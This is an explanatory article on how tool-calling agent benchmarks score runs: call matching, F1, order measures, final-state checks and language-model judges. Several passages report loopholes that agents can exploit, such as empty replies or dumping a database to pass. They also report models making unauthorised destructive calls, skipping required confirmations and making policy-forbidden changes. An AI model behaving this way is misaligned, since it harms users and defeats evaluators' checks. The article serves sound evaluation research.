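Some evaluations compare only function names, as in the Windows registry task. Suppose an attacker has added a registry value that starts a malicious program when the computer starts. The right response is to delete that value, but a model that deleted the value that starts the antivirus software would also get full marks, because it would use the same functions.

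Comparing parameter names as well would not help, because both calls would have a parameter for the name of the value to delete. Nor would it help in a share-trading example in *Switchcraft*, where the user wants to buy 150 shares. An order to sell 150 shares, or to buy 1,500, has the right function name and all the right parameter names, so only comparing the values would show that it is wrong.

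However, adding parameter values to the Windows answer key would have been hard. A policy that says only to remove unauthorised start-up programs does not specify which registry value to delete, because that depends on what is installed on the computer. The researchers would have had to describe a particular computer for each task or write a rule for recognising an acceptable value.

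## Scoring the whole sequence and its order

After matching individual calls, the program has to turn the list of hits and misses into a score for the task. BFCL does this with its all-or-nothing rule. Other rules count the matching calls, compare their order, or do both. Fernández Saura and colleagues printed the answer keys for two Windows tasks, which are short enough to work through by hand.

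### Precision, recall and F1

Suppose the model makes *m* calls, the key contains *k* calls, and *c* of the model's calls are correct. The Windows study's three measures are then:

- precision = c / m, the share of the model's calls that are in the key
- recall = c / k, the share of the key's calls that the model made
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), their harmonic mean

Substituting the first two formulas into the third gives F1 = 2c / (m + k). The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so a model can't score well by listing as many functions as possible. If it made 100 calls and three of them were the three in the key, recall would be 100% and precision 3%. Their ordinary average would be about 52%, but F1 would be about 6%.

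In the task about running programs, Llama-3-70b with documentation made all three calls in the key and added a fourth, `GetLogicalDrives`. That gives a precision of 3/4, a recall of 3/3 and an F1 of 6/7, or 86%. The same arithmetic covers the other printed results:

| Task | Documentation | Calls made | Calls in key | Correct | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running programs | Yes | 4 | 3 | 3 | 75% | 100% | 86% |
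| Running programs | No | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Registry | Yes | 5 | 5 | 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Registry | No | 5 | 5 | 4 | 80% | 80% | 80% |

F1 does not account for what each call does. The extra call to `GetLogicalDrives` is harmless because it only reports which drives exist, but it lowers F1 by 14 points. If the model had left out `QueryDosDevice` and added nothing, F1 would have been 80%, only six points lower than with the extra call, even though the program would have lost a step it needs.

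F1 is also undefined when the key is empty and the model correctly makes no calls, because the formula divides zero by zero. The evaluator has to add a rule for this case, and the obvious one is to give full marks.

### Averaging over tasks or pooling the calls

The two common ways to combine F1 scores from several tasks give different answers. For the two results without documentation, averaging the task scores gives (0 + 0.80) / 2 = 0.40. Pooling combines all the calls before computing F1. The model made ten calls, the keys contain eight, and four of the model's calls are correct, so the pooled F1 is 8/18, or 0.44.

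Pooling gives more weight to tasks with more calls. The registry task has the longer key and the better score, so the pooled score is higher than the average. With documentation, the average is 0.93 and the pooled score is 0.94. Documentation therefore raises the score on these two tasks by 53 points with averaging and 50 with pooling, even though both methods score the same calls.

Averaging is better if each task represents a job that someone wants done, and pooling is better for measuring how often individual calls are right. The difference is small here, but it can grow when a benchmark mixes one-call tasks with twenty-call tasks. If a paper reports only "F1", readers can't tell which method it used.

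### Repeated calls and loops

The answer key for the registry task lists `RegEnumValue` once, but each call returns only one value. A program reading a section with three values has to call it at least three times. Suppose a model writes out those three calls and otherwise follows the key, making seven calls. If each call in the key can match only one of the model's calls, five of the seven count as correct, so precision is 71% and F1 is 83%. If the scoring program compares the sets of distinct function names instead, all the measures are 100%.

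Evaluation software is not always clear about which rule it applies. Google Cloud's *Evaluate Gen AI agents*, the documentation for its evaluation service, defines precision as the number of the model's calls that also appear in the key, divided by all the calls the model made. Read literally, this definition gives full precision to the seven-call sequence, and also to a model that only called `RegOpenKeyEx` 50 times, although that model's recall would be just 20%.

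Ignoring repetition can also hide missing calls. One question in *NESTFUL* asks for the difference between the squares of 4 and 3, which requires two calls to `square` and a subtraction. A program that compared only distinct function names would accept a sequence with one call to `square`. Comparing parameters as well would reveal the missing call, since `square(4)` and `square(3)` are different calls, but it would not reveal that a model had made the same payment twice.

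One-to-one matching is the safer default, especially for mutating calls, which change the system. An annotator who expects a loop can mark the call as repeatable. Reporting the number of calls separately, as Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) does for every run, also makes it easy to spot a run with 50 calls where the key has five. According to ADK's *Evaluation Criteria*, this count never makes a run fail.

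### One misplaced call under several measures

Precision, recall and F1 all ignore order. The answer key for the registry task is `RegOpenKeyEx`, `RegEnumKeyEx`, `RegEnumValue`, `RegDeleteValue`, `RegCloseKey`. The first call opens a section of the registry and returns a handle, a reference that the later calls need, and `RegCloseKey` makes that handle invalid. If a model puts `RegCloseKey` first, its sequence still contains the same five calls as the answer key, so F1 stays at 100% even though there is no open handle to close yet.

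Several other measures take account of order, or at least separate it from the choice of calls:

- **Exact match** is 1 if the model made the same calls in the same order as the key, and otherwise 0.
- **In-order match** is 1 if the model made all the key's calls in the key's order. Extra calls may come between them.
- **Any-order match** is 1 if the model made all the key's calls, whatever the order and whatever it added.
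- **Longest common subsequence** is the longest series of calls that occurs in both sequences in the same order, not necessarily side by side. Dividing its length by the length of the key gives a score from 0 to 1.
- **Edit distance** is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other. Evaluators often divide it by the length of the longer sequence.
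- **Kendall's tau** looks at every pair of calls that both sequences contain. It is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. It runs from −1 for a complete reversal to 1 for the same order.

The table applies them to three faulty versions of the registry sequence. The last is the one that Llama-3-70b wrote without documentation.

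| Measure | `RegCloseKey` moved to the front | `RegCloseKey` moved to second place | `RegQueryValueEx` instead of `RegEnumValue` |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Exact match | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| In-order match | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Any-order match | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Longest common subsequence | 4/5 | 4/5 | 4/5 |
| Edit distance | 2 (0.4 of the length) | 2 (0.4) | 1 (0.2) |
| Kendall's tau | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 |

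With the closing call at the front, the other four calls are still in the right order, so the longest common subsequence covers 4/5 of the calls. Correcting the sequence takes one deletion and one insertion. Five calls make ten pairs, and the four pairs that include the closing call are in the wrong order, so Kendall's tau is (6 − 4) / 10 = 0.2.

The longest common subsequence gives all three versions the same score, but they would behave very differently. The version with `RegQueryValueEx` may be perfectly good. If `RegCloseKey` comes first, it fails because there is no handle yet, but the other calls can still run and delete the value, leaving the section open at the end. If `RegCloseKey` comes second, the program closes the section before using it, so the deletion fails. Kendall's tau still scores this version higher than the one with `RegCloseKey` first, because the closing call has moved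 a shorter distance.

In the task about running programs, the model with documentation called `GetLogicalDriveStrings` and `QueryDosDevice` before `NtQuerySystemInformation`, which comes first in the key. This order was valid, because `NtQuerySystemInformation` can come anywhere in the sequence. Yet Kendall's tau, calculated without the extra call, is −1/3, worse than for either of the broken registry sequences. These measures show how far a sequence is from the key, which is a poor guide to whether it will work unless the key's order is the only possible one.

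### What evaluation toolkits count as a match

Developers who build their own agents often use ready-made software for this comparison. Google Cloud and ADK both offer exact, in-order and any-order matching as defined above. LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, has four modes in its agentevals package, which LangChain's *Agent Evals* describes. The names don't line up:

| What the rule requires | Google | LangChain |
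|---|---|---|
| Same calls, same order, nothing extra | exact | `strict` |
| All the key's calls in order, extras allowed | in-order | none |
| Same calls in any order, nothing extra | none | `unordered` |
| All the key's calls in any order, extras allowed | any-order | `superset` |
| No calls beyond those in the key | none | `subset` |

LangChain's `unordered` mode fails runs with a harmless extra look-up, which Google's any-order match would pass. The `subset` mode is useful for checking that an agent stayed within its remit, but only alongside another test, because a model that makes no calls also passes.

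The `strict` mode also compares message structure. A model can therefore make the right calls in the right order and still fail because it put two calls in one message where the key has them in two. By default, agentevals requires identical parameters, but developers can ignore parameters or write their own comparison rule for a particular function. An example on the package's download page, PyPI's *AgentEvals*, ignores capitalization in a city's name.

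LangChain has no mode for the common requirement that one call come before another while the rest of the run is unconstrained. It recommends `strict` for checking that an agent looked up a policy before authorising something, but `strict` also rejects any additional look-up. The PyPI page suggests `unordered` for an agent that reads the company's policy at some point before authorising money for a pizza party. If the authorisation is itself a tool call, `unordered` would also accept an agent that authorised the money before reading the policy.

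Google's in-order match handles the pizza party correctly, but it accepts any extra call, including another authorisation. How much this matters depends on what the extra call does. Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SABER*, compared the number of calls in τ-bench runs with the number in successful reference runs, counting mutating and read-only calls separately. For Claude Sonnet 4 on the airline tasks, each additional mismatch in the number of mutating calls was associated with 96% lower odds of success, compared with 19% lower odds for read-only calls.

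Part of that contrast comes from the benchmark's design, because success in τ-bench depends mainly on the final database, which a read-only call cannot change. The practical advice still seems sound. An evaluator who wants to allow extra calls could accept any number of extra reads but require the mutating calls to match one for one.

ADK uses exact matching by default. It scores each turn of a conversation 1 or 0 and averages the scores, so a conversation with four matching turns out of five scores 0.8. If the developer sets the passing score at 0.8, that conversation passes even if the model cancelled the wrong order in the turn that didn't match.

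### How benchmarks score sequences

*TaskBench* (Shen, Song and colleagues, 2023), an early benchmark in this field, records each task as a graph whose nodes are tools and whose edges are the links between them. It computes F1 separately for nodes and edges, and a predicted edge counts only if the tools at both ends are right. On tasks using AI models from the Hugging Face platform, GPT-4 had a node F1 of 82% and an edge F1 of 55%. The other nine models in the main comparison also did much worse on edges than on nodes.

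Shen and colleagues conclude that models have more trouble with the relationships between tools than with choosing the tools. But part of the gap between node F1 and edge F1 comes from how the scores are calculated. The registry sequence has five calls and four links between neighbours. If a model understands the order but replaces `RegEnumValue` with `RegQueryValueEx`, four of the five calls are still correct, but the links on both sides of the wrong call are broken. Node F1 is then 80% and edge F1 is 50%, a 30-point gap from one wrong choice.

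Some edges may also be arbitrary. In TaskBench's set of everyday services, such as shopping and web search, any of the 40 tools can follow any other. GPT-4's edge F1 was 83% on simple chains but 42% on branching tasks. Its node F1 was above 96% on both, so wrong choices of tool can't explain a drop that large. GPT-4 may have misunderstood the branching requests or connected the tools in another sensible way.

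NESTFUL's scores show how much depends on the strictness of the measure. Its researchers gave GPT-4o, in its August 2024 version, three worked examples in the prompt and scored its answers in several ways:

| Measure | GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| F1 for function names | 0.74 |
| Partial match: share of calls that match, including parameters | 0.38 |
| Full match: the whole sequence matches, including parameters | 0.28 |
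| Win rate: running the calls gives the recorded answer | 0.60 |

The model reached the recorded answer on 60% of tasks and matched the full sequence on 28%, so on at least 32% of tasks it got the right answer with a sequence that differed from the key. One NESTFUL problem shows how easily this can happen. The task is to find the radius of a circle that covers half of a square poster 3.4 feet wide. The key calculates the area of the square, divides by 2, divides by pi and takes the square root, which gives 1.3564. Dividing by pi first and then by 2 gives the same answer and the same list of function names, but the two division calls have different parameters, so the full match is 0 and the partial match is 2/4.

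Some weaker models had the opposite result. With three examples, xLAM-8x22b had a full match of 17% but a win rate of 6%. This is odd because the researchers had run every sequence in the key and kept only those that produced the recorded answer, so an identical sequence should also produce it. Perhaps the matching program doesn't check something that affects the result when the calls run, such as the labels that pass one call's output to the next.

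*TRAJECT-Bench* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) separates tasks with independent calls from tasks in which each call needs the output of an earlier one. It stores independent calls as an unordered set and dependent calls as a chain. Its exact-match score compares only tool names, and a separate score covers parameters. Its inclusion score is recall, the share of the key's tools that the model used.

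On the harder, indirectly worded requests with independent calls, Claude 3.7 scored 0.554 on inclusion and 0.135 on exact match. The gap is roughly what one would expect, since a model that finds each tool 55% of the time will seldom find all of them. Extra calls also lower exact match but not inclusion. For example, some models that needed information about Zurich airport also requested the codes of every airport in the world.

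The chain results suggest that capable models seldom put two calls in the wrong order when one needs the other's output. A run with all the right tools in the wrong order would score 0 on exact match and 1 on inclusion. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.807 on exact match and 0.821 on inclusion, so if inclusion is an average over tasks, at most 1.4% of its runs had only the order wrong. For Claude 3.7 the limit is 14%. He and colleagues suggest that dependencies and ordering make the chains harder than the simply worded independent tasks, but for the stronger models nearly all the failures must have involved a missing or wrong tool.

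### Recording only the order that matters

An answer key written as a list fixes the order of every pair of calls, even when the order doesn't matter. The annotator can instead record a partial order, which specifies only which calls must come before which others. *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* represents NESTFUL's solutions this way, as a set of calls and a set of links that show where one call uses another's output.

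For the registry task, suppose that the value to delete is in the section the program opens, and that the program learns its name from `RegEnumValue`. Five rules are then enough:

1. `RegOpenKeyEx` before `RegEnumKeyEx`
2. `RegOpenKeyEx` before `RegEnumValue`
3. `RegEnumValue` before `RegDeleteValue`
4. `RegEnumKeyEx` before `RegCloseKey`
5. `RegDeleteValue` before `RegCloseKey`

Five calls can be ordered in 120 ways, and three of these satisfy all the rules. Both versions with a misplaced `RegCloseKey` fail because they break rules 4 and 5. In the task about running programs, `QueryDosDevice` needs the name of a drive, which `GetLogicalDriveStrings` can supply. The only rule is that `GetLogicalDriveStrings` comes before `QueryDosDevice`, and the model's sequence satisfied it.

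It is better to require all the rules than to give credit for each one, because partial credit changes when the annotator lists rules that already follow from the others. With `RegCloseKey` at the front, the sequence satisfies three of the five rules, or 60%. If the annotator adds the three rules that follow from those five, such as `RegOpenKeyEx` before `RegCloseKey`, the same sequence satisfies four out of eight, or 50%.

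*ParaAgent* (2026) gives a language model instructions for deciding whether one tool must run before another. The order is necessary if the later tool needs a value that only the earlier one can supply, or something that the earlier one created or changed. It is not necessary if the tools merely tend to appear in that order or both use a city or date supplied by the user.

Taken literally, that definition does not cover rule 5, because `RegCloseKey` does not depend on `RegDeleteValue`. The order still matters because the deletion needs the section to be open. An answer key built only from the values that calls pass to one another would accept the version with `RegCloseKey` second, even though the deletion would then fail. Annotators therefore also need to look for calls that close, delete or cancel something and put them after the calls that use it.

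*SkillGraph* (2026) argues that tool descriptions do not contain these dependencies at all, and that one can recover them only from records of past runs. That seems too strong. If one function requires a car ID and another returns car IDs, their descriptions strongly suggest the dependency. Records of past runs can also mislead, because they include orders that are only habits. *Enabling Extensible Embodied Capabilities with Tools* (2026) addresses this problem in tests for robots. It stores order as pairs of the form "a before b" and deliberately includes unusual but valid orders, such as examining the immediate surroundings before planning a route. A model that has only memorised the usual order should do badly on these.

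Sometimes the order comes from the instructions. In *CCTU* (2026), the user's request may state that the model must call one tool before another, and a language model turns each statement into an ordered list. The pizza party example is similar, because nothing technical prevents the agent from spending the money before reading the policy. A program can check a rule like this by comparing the positions of the two calls in the sequence.

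Two other benchmarks use looser versions of the idea. The edge legality rate in *GRAFT* (2026) is the share of pairs of neighbouring calls whose order a graph of tool dependencies permits. It needs no answer key for the individual task, but it doesn't directly test links between calls that are further apart. For example, it would miss the direct link between `RegDeleteValue` and the call it depends on, `RegOpenKeyEx`, which comes three places earlier in the answer key for the registry example. *M^3-Bench* (2025) ignores order within each step of a run and lets a call match the key even if it comes in a later step. A model that first searches for the wrong thing can therefore still get credit for a later correct search. That is fair for a search, but not for deleting files, because deleting the right file doesn't restore the wrong one.

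### Lists of accepted sequences

The other option is to write out every sequence that should pass. Cuadron and colleagues did this for some tasks in τ-bench Verified, their corrected version of the airline and retail tasks. In one airline task, the customer needs three changes to a reservation: economy-class flights, a different passenger and three bags. The original key had the three calls in that order. Cuadron and colleagues replaced it with three accepted orders, all with the same parameters.

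Three calls can come in six orders, so the revised key still leaves out half of them. Three is also the number that remains when one particular call must precede one other. That might be the reason here, since a passenger's free baggage allowance depends on the cabin, and it would make sense to change the cabin before adding bags. A partial order would state the rule explicitly, whereas someone checking a bare list has to work it out. (Because τ-bench compares final databases, a correct run in another order would fail only if it left the database in a different state.)

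Lists of acceptable orders get long quickly. Five independent searches can come in 120 orders, and a partial order covers them all without any ordering rules. It is also easy to leave an order out of a list by mistake. In a retail task with three separate returns, the revised key lists five of the six possible orders, with no obvious reason to exclude the sixth.

A list of accepted sequences can allow for different calls, which a single partial order cannot. The registry rules still reject `RegQueryValueEx` in any position because they require `RegEnumValue`. An annotator who considers both functions acceptable could write one partial order for each and accept a run that satisfies either. The annotator would not have to list permutations but would still have to think of the alternative functions.

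## Checking the result instead of the calls

A partial order or a list of accepted sequences covers only the routes an annotator thought of. If the functions can run, the evaluator can ignore the route and look at what the calls did. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) describes how τ-bench uses a final-state check, in which a model solves a task if it leaves the system in a state equivalent to the one the reference sequence produces.

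### Running both sequences from the same start

In τ-bench's water-bottle task, the customer can either return one item or exchange two others. The check works like this:

1. The scoring program loads a fresh copy of the shop's database.
2. It runs the single call in the answer key, `return_delivered_order_items`, with the water bottle's ID and the customer's credit card as parameters. The order's status changes to "return requested".
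3. It loads another fresh copy, and the model makes its calls on this one while talking to the simulated customer.
4. When the conversation ends, the program compares the two databases.

To compare the databases, τ-bench turns each one into a hash, a short code computed from all its contents. If the codes match, the databases are the same. The functions are deterministic, meaning the same call on the same data always has the same effect, so any difference must come from the calls.

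*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a test of this scorer. The researchers replayed a successful run, which scored 1. They then changed one database write so that it was still well formed but did the wrong thing, and the score fell to 0.

The expected database comes from the annotators' own calls, so a mistake in those calls can make the database wrong too. If the annotators had returned the wrong item, a model that returned the right one would fail.

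### Checking what the model tells the user

The customer in the water-bottle task also wants to know how much each option would save, and the database can't show whether the model told them. τ-bench therefore checks the model's messages for the strings "54.04" and "41.64". Yao and colleagues multiply the result of this check by the result of the database check. Each is 0 or 1, so a model that returns the bottle but mentions only one amount scores 0.

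The text check is crude, since a model that swapped the two sums would still pass. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found another loophole in 2% of the airline tasks and 3.6% of the retail tasks, where the expected answer is text copied straight from the database. An agent that printed the entire database would pass these tasks.

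A run that passes both checks may still break the policy. The shop's rules require the customer's confirmation before a return, but Yao and colleagues point out that a model can skip this step and still get full marks.

### BFCL's check after every turn

Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *CAREFUL-Bench*, read the code of the program that scores BFCL's multi-turn tasks. It keeps two copies of each simulated service and runs the model's calls on one and the reference calls on the other. After each of the user's turns, it applies two tests:

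- The public contents of the two copies must be the same.
- Every value that the reference calls returned in that turn must appear among the values the model has obtained so far, in any order.

The second test, which compares returned values, is needed because look-ups don't change the system's state. In BFCL's basic multi-turn category, 532 of the 1,142 reference calls only read information, so comparing states alone would ignore nearly half of the answer key. According to EvalScope's *BFCL-v3*, the state test suits calls that write or delete, and the returned-value test suits queries.

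The returned-value test also brings back some of the strictness of matching calls. Suppose BFCL had a task like the Windows one about listing running programs. A model that took a snapshot of the programs would get much the same information as one that called the functions in the key, but it would fail the turn because the returned values would have a different form.

Checking after every turn also constrains when a model can make its calls. If a model carries out the user's next request before the user makes it, the two copies differ at the end of that turn. Liu and Han list this among the ways a model can meet the user's request and still fail. τ-bench compares databases only at the end of the conversation, so it would accept the early call.

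BFCL does not compare private fields, such as the model's current folder. A model can move into the wrong folder without penalty until it does something there that affects what BFCL checks.

### What a state check allows and what it requires

A final-state check accepts any sequence of calls that produces the right final state, so the model can make independent changes in any order and look things up any number of times. It also gives credit when the model recovers from a mistake. *Switchcraft* reports that, depending on the model, between 12% and 45% of the BFCL turns marked correct contained at least one failed call. An exact comparison with the reference sequence would have rejected all of those turns.

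Checking the result requires a simulator that the evaluator can reset. Zhu and colleagues recommend clearing all leftover data before each task and freezing the environment when the benchmark is released. They show that changes to live websites broke 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome section of OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a computer. As a result, OSWorld understated one leading agent's performance on that section by 28 percentage points.

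A good simulator takes a lot of work to build and revise. *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) proposes having a language model simulate the system instead, guided by a written scenario that includes the relevant facts and the expected final state. This should make new tasks easier to create, but any mistake by the simulating model can affect the score.

For the Windows policies, evaluators could use a virtual machine, a simulated computer they can restore to a saved state. They would have to plant the problem each policy addresses, such as an unauthorised start-up program, and compare the registry afterwards. But Windows constantly writes to its registry in the background, so two complete copies would rarely match.

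### Irrelevant differences and real damage

The same problem occurs in purpose-built simulators. Vaghasiya and colleagues examined 25 failed BFCL conversations and found that 20 had failed because the states differed. In some of these the model had left out a necessary action, while in others the states differed only in a punctuation mark or a field irrelevant to the request.

A task can also have more than one correct final state. In one τ-bench airline task, the answer key accepted a new booking only if it included no checked bags. Cuadron and colleagues changed the key to accept either no bags or three free ones, because the policy allowed both.

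An evaluator can avoid irrelevant differences by checking only the conditions that matter. τ²-bench does this in its telecom tasks. According to *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026), it scores 94 of the 114 tasks by testing particular facts about the final state, and the other 20 by testing such facts together with the model's actions. A condition might be that the customer's mobile data works again, but this would still hold if the model had also cancelled another customer's contract. Zhu and colleagues therefore recommend also comparing things that should not change. The evaluator has to decide, field by field, which differences are harmless.

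Evaluators who give partial credit for a nearly correct state still have to make that decision. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) compares a graded measure of overlap between final states with a stricter success score, which also requires accurate information, no side effects and compliance with instructions. Of GPT-5.4's runs with an overlap of at least 0.8, 52% failed the stricter test. GPT-5.4 had a slightly higher average overlap than Claude 4.5 Opus (0.865 against 0.848) but a lower success rate (41.5% against 48.8%).

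Checking only the final state can miss harmful actions that are later undone. A model that deletes a file and then recreates it ends in the right state, but on a real computer it might have lost the file if the second step had failed. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes comparing each run's writes with a list of those the user authorised. Kovalenko and Redchych did something similar for BFCL, replaying the runs of 11 open models and counting destructive calls that were not in the reference sequence. The ranking hardly changed, but the leading model's score fell by 14.5 percentage points.

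That figure probably overstates the harm. All the runs behind it had passed BFCL's own check, so the extra calls had left no visible difference at the end of the turns that check compared. The definition of "destructive" is also broad and includes overwriting a file and pressing a car's brake pedal. Writing the same text to a file twice would count against a model, even though the repeat would be harmless.

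Their findings on whether models ask for confirmation before destructive calls are harder to dismiss. In BFCL's basic category, 322 of the 734 reference turns contain a destructive call, and the scripted user never answers a request for permission, so a model that stops to ask fails the turn. The researchers then added a user who does answer. Even then, 712 conversations required a destructive call, and no model completed more than six of them with every such call confirmed.

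### When the right outcome is no change

Some τ-bench customers ask for things the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The model should refuse, so the expected database is the same as the starting one, and a model that does nothing will also match it.

Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returns only empty responses would pass 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent based on GPT-4o, which could read the policy and use every function, scored 35% on the airline tasks. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* gives a lower retail figure of five of the 115 tasks, about 4%, perhaps because it counts only tasks that also require no particular answer to the customer.

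These tasks do test restraint. GPT-4o's airline score would have been at least 38% if it had refused every time it should have, so it must sometimes have made a change that the policy did not allow. But a model can also pass without understanding the rule or even looking at the booking. Vaghasiya and colleagues describe a run in which a customer asked to return two orders and the model transferred the customer to a human. The database stayed the same, and the run passed.

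The overall score is hard to interpret because in 19 of the 50 airline tasks (38%), the model should make no changes. A model that scores 50% might have passed all 19 of these and only six of the other 31, or it might have passed 25 of the 31 and made forbidden changes in all 19. Evaluators could report the two groups separately, alongside the score of an agent that does nothing. They could also require the model to tell the customer why it refused.

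BFCL has a similar problem in the turns where its answer key is empty because the model lacks a value or function it needs. Liu and Han found that the scoring program skips these turns. A model that guesses is penalised only if its guess affects a later comparison.

To see what this hides, Liu and Han used 223 pairs of complete and incomplete requests. GPT-5.4 attempted a state-changing call on 83.4% of the complete requests and held back on 78.0% of the incomplete ones. Its average of 80.7% was the highest of seven models; always acting or always holding back would give 50%. BFCL's own score ranked GPT-5.4 sixth on the incomplete tasks. When Liu and Han added a line telling it to act without asking, its BFCL scores rose by 13.5 to 23.5 points, with no detectable change in how well it distinguished the two kinds of request. Tuning a model to this score could easily produce one that asks too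 rarely.

### Do state-changing calls decide success?

Cuadron and colleagues argue that an agent's few mutating calls largely determine whether it succeeds. Their evidence is a logistic regression, a statistical model that estimates how the odds of success change with each factor, here the mismatches between a run's call counts and those of a successful reference run. Each figure below is the number by which one additional mismatch multiplies the odds of success:

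| Model and tasks | Mutating mismatch | Non-mutating mismatch | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, airline | 0.04 | 0.81 | 297 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, retail | 0.08 | 0.91 | 690 |
| GPT-5, airline | 0.13 | 0.96 | 297 |
| GPT-5, retail | 0.35 | 0.99 | 690 |
| Qwen3-Thinking, airline | 0.09 | 0.89 | 297 |
| Qwen3-Thinking, retail | 0.45 | 0.98 | 345 |

Suppose Claude Sonnet 4 has an 80% chance of completing an airline task, or odds of 4 to 1. One mutating mismatch multiplies the odds by 0.04, giving 0.16 to 1, or a chance of about 14%. One non-mutating mismatch gives odds of 3.24 to 1, or about 76%.

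Much of this contrast follows from τ-bench's scoring, which look-ups cannot affect directly. A missing write almost always leaves the wrong final database, and an extra write usually does too. Randomly adding or removing calls in successful runs would therefore produce a similar contrast, whatever model the runs came from. The replay test showed this mechanism when altering one write changed a score from 1 to 0.

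The figures for non-mutating calls are in a way more informative, because the scoring rule does not link those calls to the final database. For GPT-5 on both sets of tasks, and for Qwen3-Thinking on retail, the regression found no clear effect. Claude Sonnet 4's 0.81 suggests that its unusual look-ups accompanied other problems. It may have skipped a look-up and then written the wrong value. The regression compares only the number of writes, so cancelling the wrong booking instead of the right one does not count as a mutating mismatch. The regression may therefore attribute some of the effect of such errors to the look-ups.

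There are two smaller reasons for caution. Mutating calls make up only 14% to 18% of the steps, so a missing mutating call usually leaves out more of the job than a missing look-up. The 297 airline runs come from 50 tasks, about six runs each, and we learn less from repeated runs of one task than from runs of different tasks.

An experiment by Cuadron and colleagues provides better evidence. Requiring the agent to get the simulated user's confirmation before each mutating call raised Qwen3-Thinking's success on their corrected airline tasks from 58.0% to 68.7%. Adding a reminder of the rules before those calls raised it to 78.7%. However, the experiment did not test the effect of giving the agent the same help before look-ups.

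### Using a language model as the judge

Many useful tasks have no fixed final state. The right answer to a question about today's news changes daily, and two good summaries of the same news can differ in every sentence. For such tasks, evaluators often use a model judge, a language model that takes the record of a run and labels the run acceptable or unacceptable.

*LiveMCPBench* (Mo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to 95 everyday tasks, such as finding tickets or analysing a spreadsheet. The agent can use 527 tools, connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to outside software. The judge receives the task, the tool descriptions, the full record of the run and a list of key points that the agent must accomplish. It then returns "success" or "failure". The agent can take any route that the judge accepts as valid.

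With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, verdicts on runs by Claude models agreed with human verdicts 79% of the time, according to the results section (the introduction gives 81%). Agreement was about 75% with GPT-4.1 Mini as the judge, and only 60% to 70% with some other models. Raw agreement can make a judge look better than it is. DeepSeek-V3 judged that Claude Sonnet 4 passed 79% of the tasks. If humans would also have passed about 79% of its runs, a judge that approved everything would have agreed with them just as often.

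A judge can also be consistent without being right. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), a judge's verdicts on τ²-bench matched each other 98.2% of the time but matched the benchmark's own scoring only 56.2% of the time. The benchmark makes mistakes too, so this disagreement does not show whether the judge or the benchmark was wrong, but they cannot both be reliable. The same paper cites work in which judges detected only 45% of the faults in runs that ended with a correct answer. Judges can also pass the do-nothing agent. Zhu and colleagues found that the judge in WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks, accepted an empty reply when the correct answer was "N/A".

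Published reliability figures need to be read with some care because, as *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) notes, studies of tool calling have usually reported one overall agreement rate from a small sample. An average of 87%, for example, is weak evidence of how well a judge performs on long or difficult runs.

### Twenty-three runs of LiveMCPBench

Vaghasiya and colleagues ran LiveMCPBench 23 times on the same agent, MiniMax-M2.7, with the same settings. Scores ranged from 57.9% (55 of 95 tasks) to 76.8% (73 tasks), with a mean of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 percentage points. Someone who ran the benchmark once for each of two equally good agents could easily conclude that one was much better.

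The scoring software, OpenBench, differs from the method Mo and colleagues describe. They gave every task a fixed, verified list of key points. OpenBench has a language model write new key points from the task description in every run, and uses the human-written steps only if that fails. The same behaviour can therefore pass in one run and fail in another that has a more demanding list. A second request to a model produces the verdict, and the default judge is GPT-4.1 Mini instead of DeepSeek-V3.

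Mo and colleagues found that most judges agreed with humans more often when they used key points written by a model rather than by people, although DeepSeek-V3 made the best use of the human ones. But the criteria keep changing when key points are newly written, which makes scores harder to compare.

Vaghasiya and colleagues acknowledge that judging accounts for only part of the variation. They repeated whole runs, so the agent could choose different tools each time and succeed in one run but fail in another. If each task independently had a 69.4% chance of success, the standard deviation of a 95-task score would be 4.7 points. A mixture of easy and hard tasks with the same average would give a smaller figure. The observed standard deviation of 5.4 points is only an estimate from 23 runs, but it suggests that the verdicts on many tasks changed from run to run, or that something such as an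 unavailable tool affected several tasks at once. It does not show whether the agent or the judge caused more of the variation.

To separate them, an evaluator would save one set of runs and have the judge score it repeatedly with the same key points, so that any variation came from the judge. Scoring the same runs with new key points each time would show how much variation the key points add. The evaluator would need fresh runs of the agent only after these two steps.

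*SkillForgeBench* (2026) reports the first step on a small scale. A judge scored the same runs of 50 tasks twice, making 941 decisions each time. It agreed with humans on about 96% of them, and its two sets of verdicts differed from each other about as often as from the human verdicts. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was about 0.90. The tasks were different from LiveMCPBench's, but the result shows that a model judge can be consistent.

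### State checks first, a judge for the rest

An evaluator can also limit what the judge decides. τ²-bench moved toward this in March 2026. According to *When Should an Agent Refresh?*, most retail tasks now combine the database check with statements about the conversation that a language model judges, although only 40 tasks contain such statements. Scores from before and after the change are not comparable. *Agent Self-Improvement with Frozen Weights* (2026) gives the same warning about version 2.0.0, released in October 2026.

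Vaghasiya and colleagues built a benchmark called Tool-Veritas around this idea. After each turn, a program checks facts about a simulated system, such as whether a file exists or a calendar contains an appointment. If a required check fails, the task fails. A judge considers only what a program can't easily test, such as whether the model explained itself properly, and cannot overturn a failed check. A model may correct a failed call within a limited number of attempts, and the benchmark records successes after a correction separately from first-time ones.

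The researchers tested the benchmark with six models on 70 tasks. Its results matched the experts' judgments in 401 of 420 cases, or 95.5%. In all 19 disagreements, the benchmark failed a run that the experts accepted.

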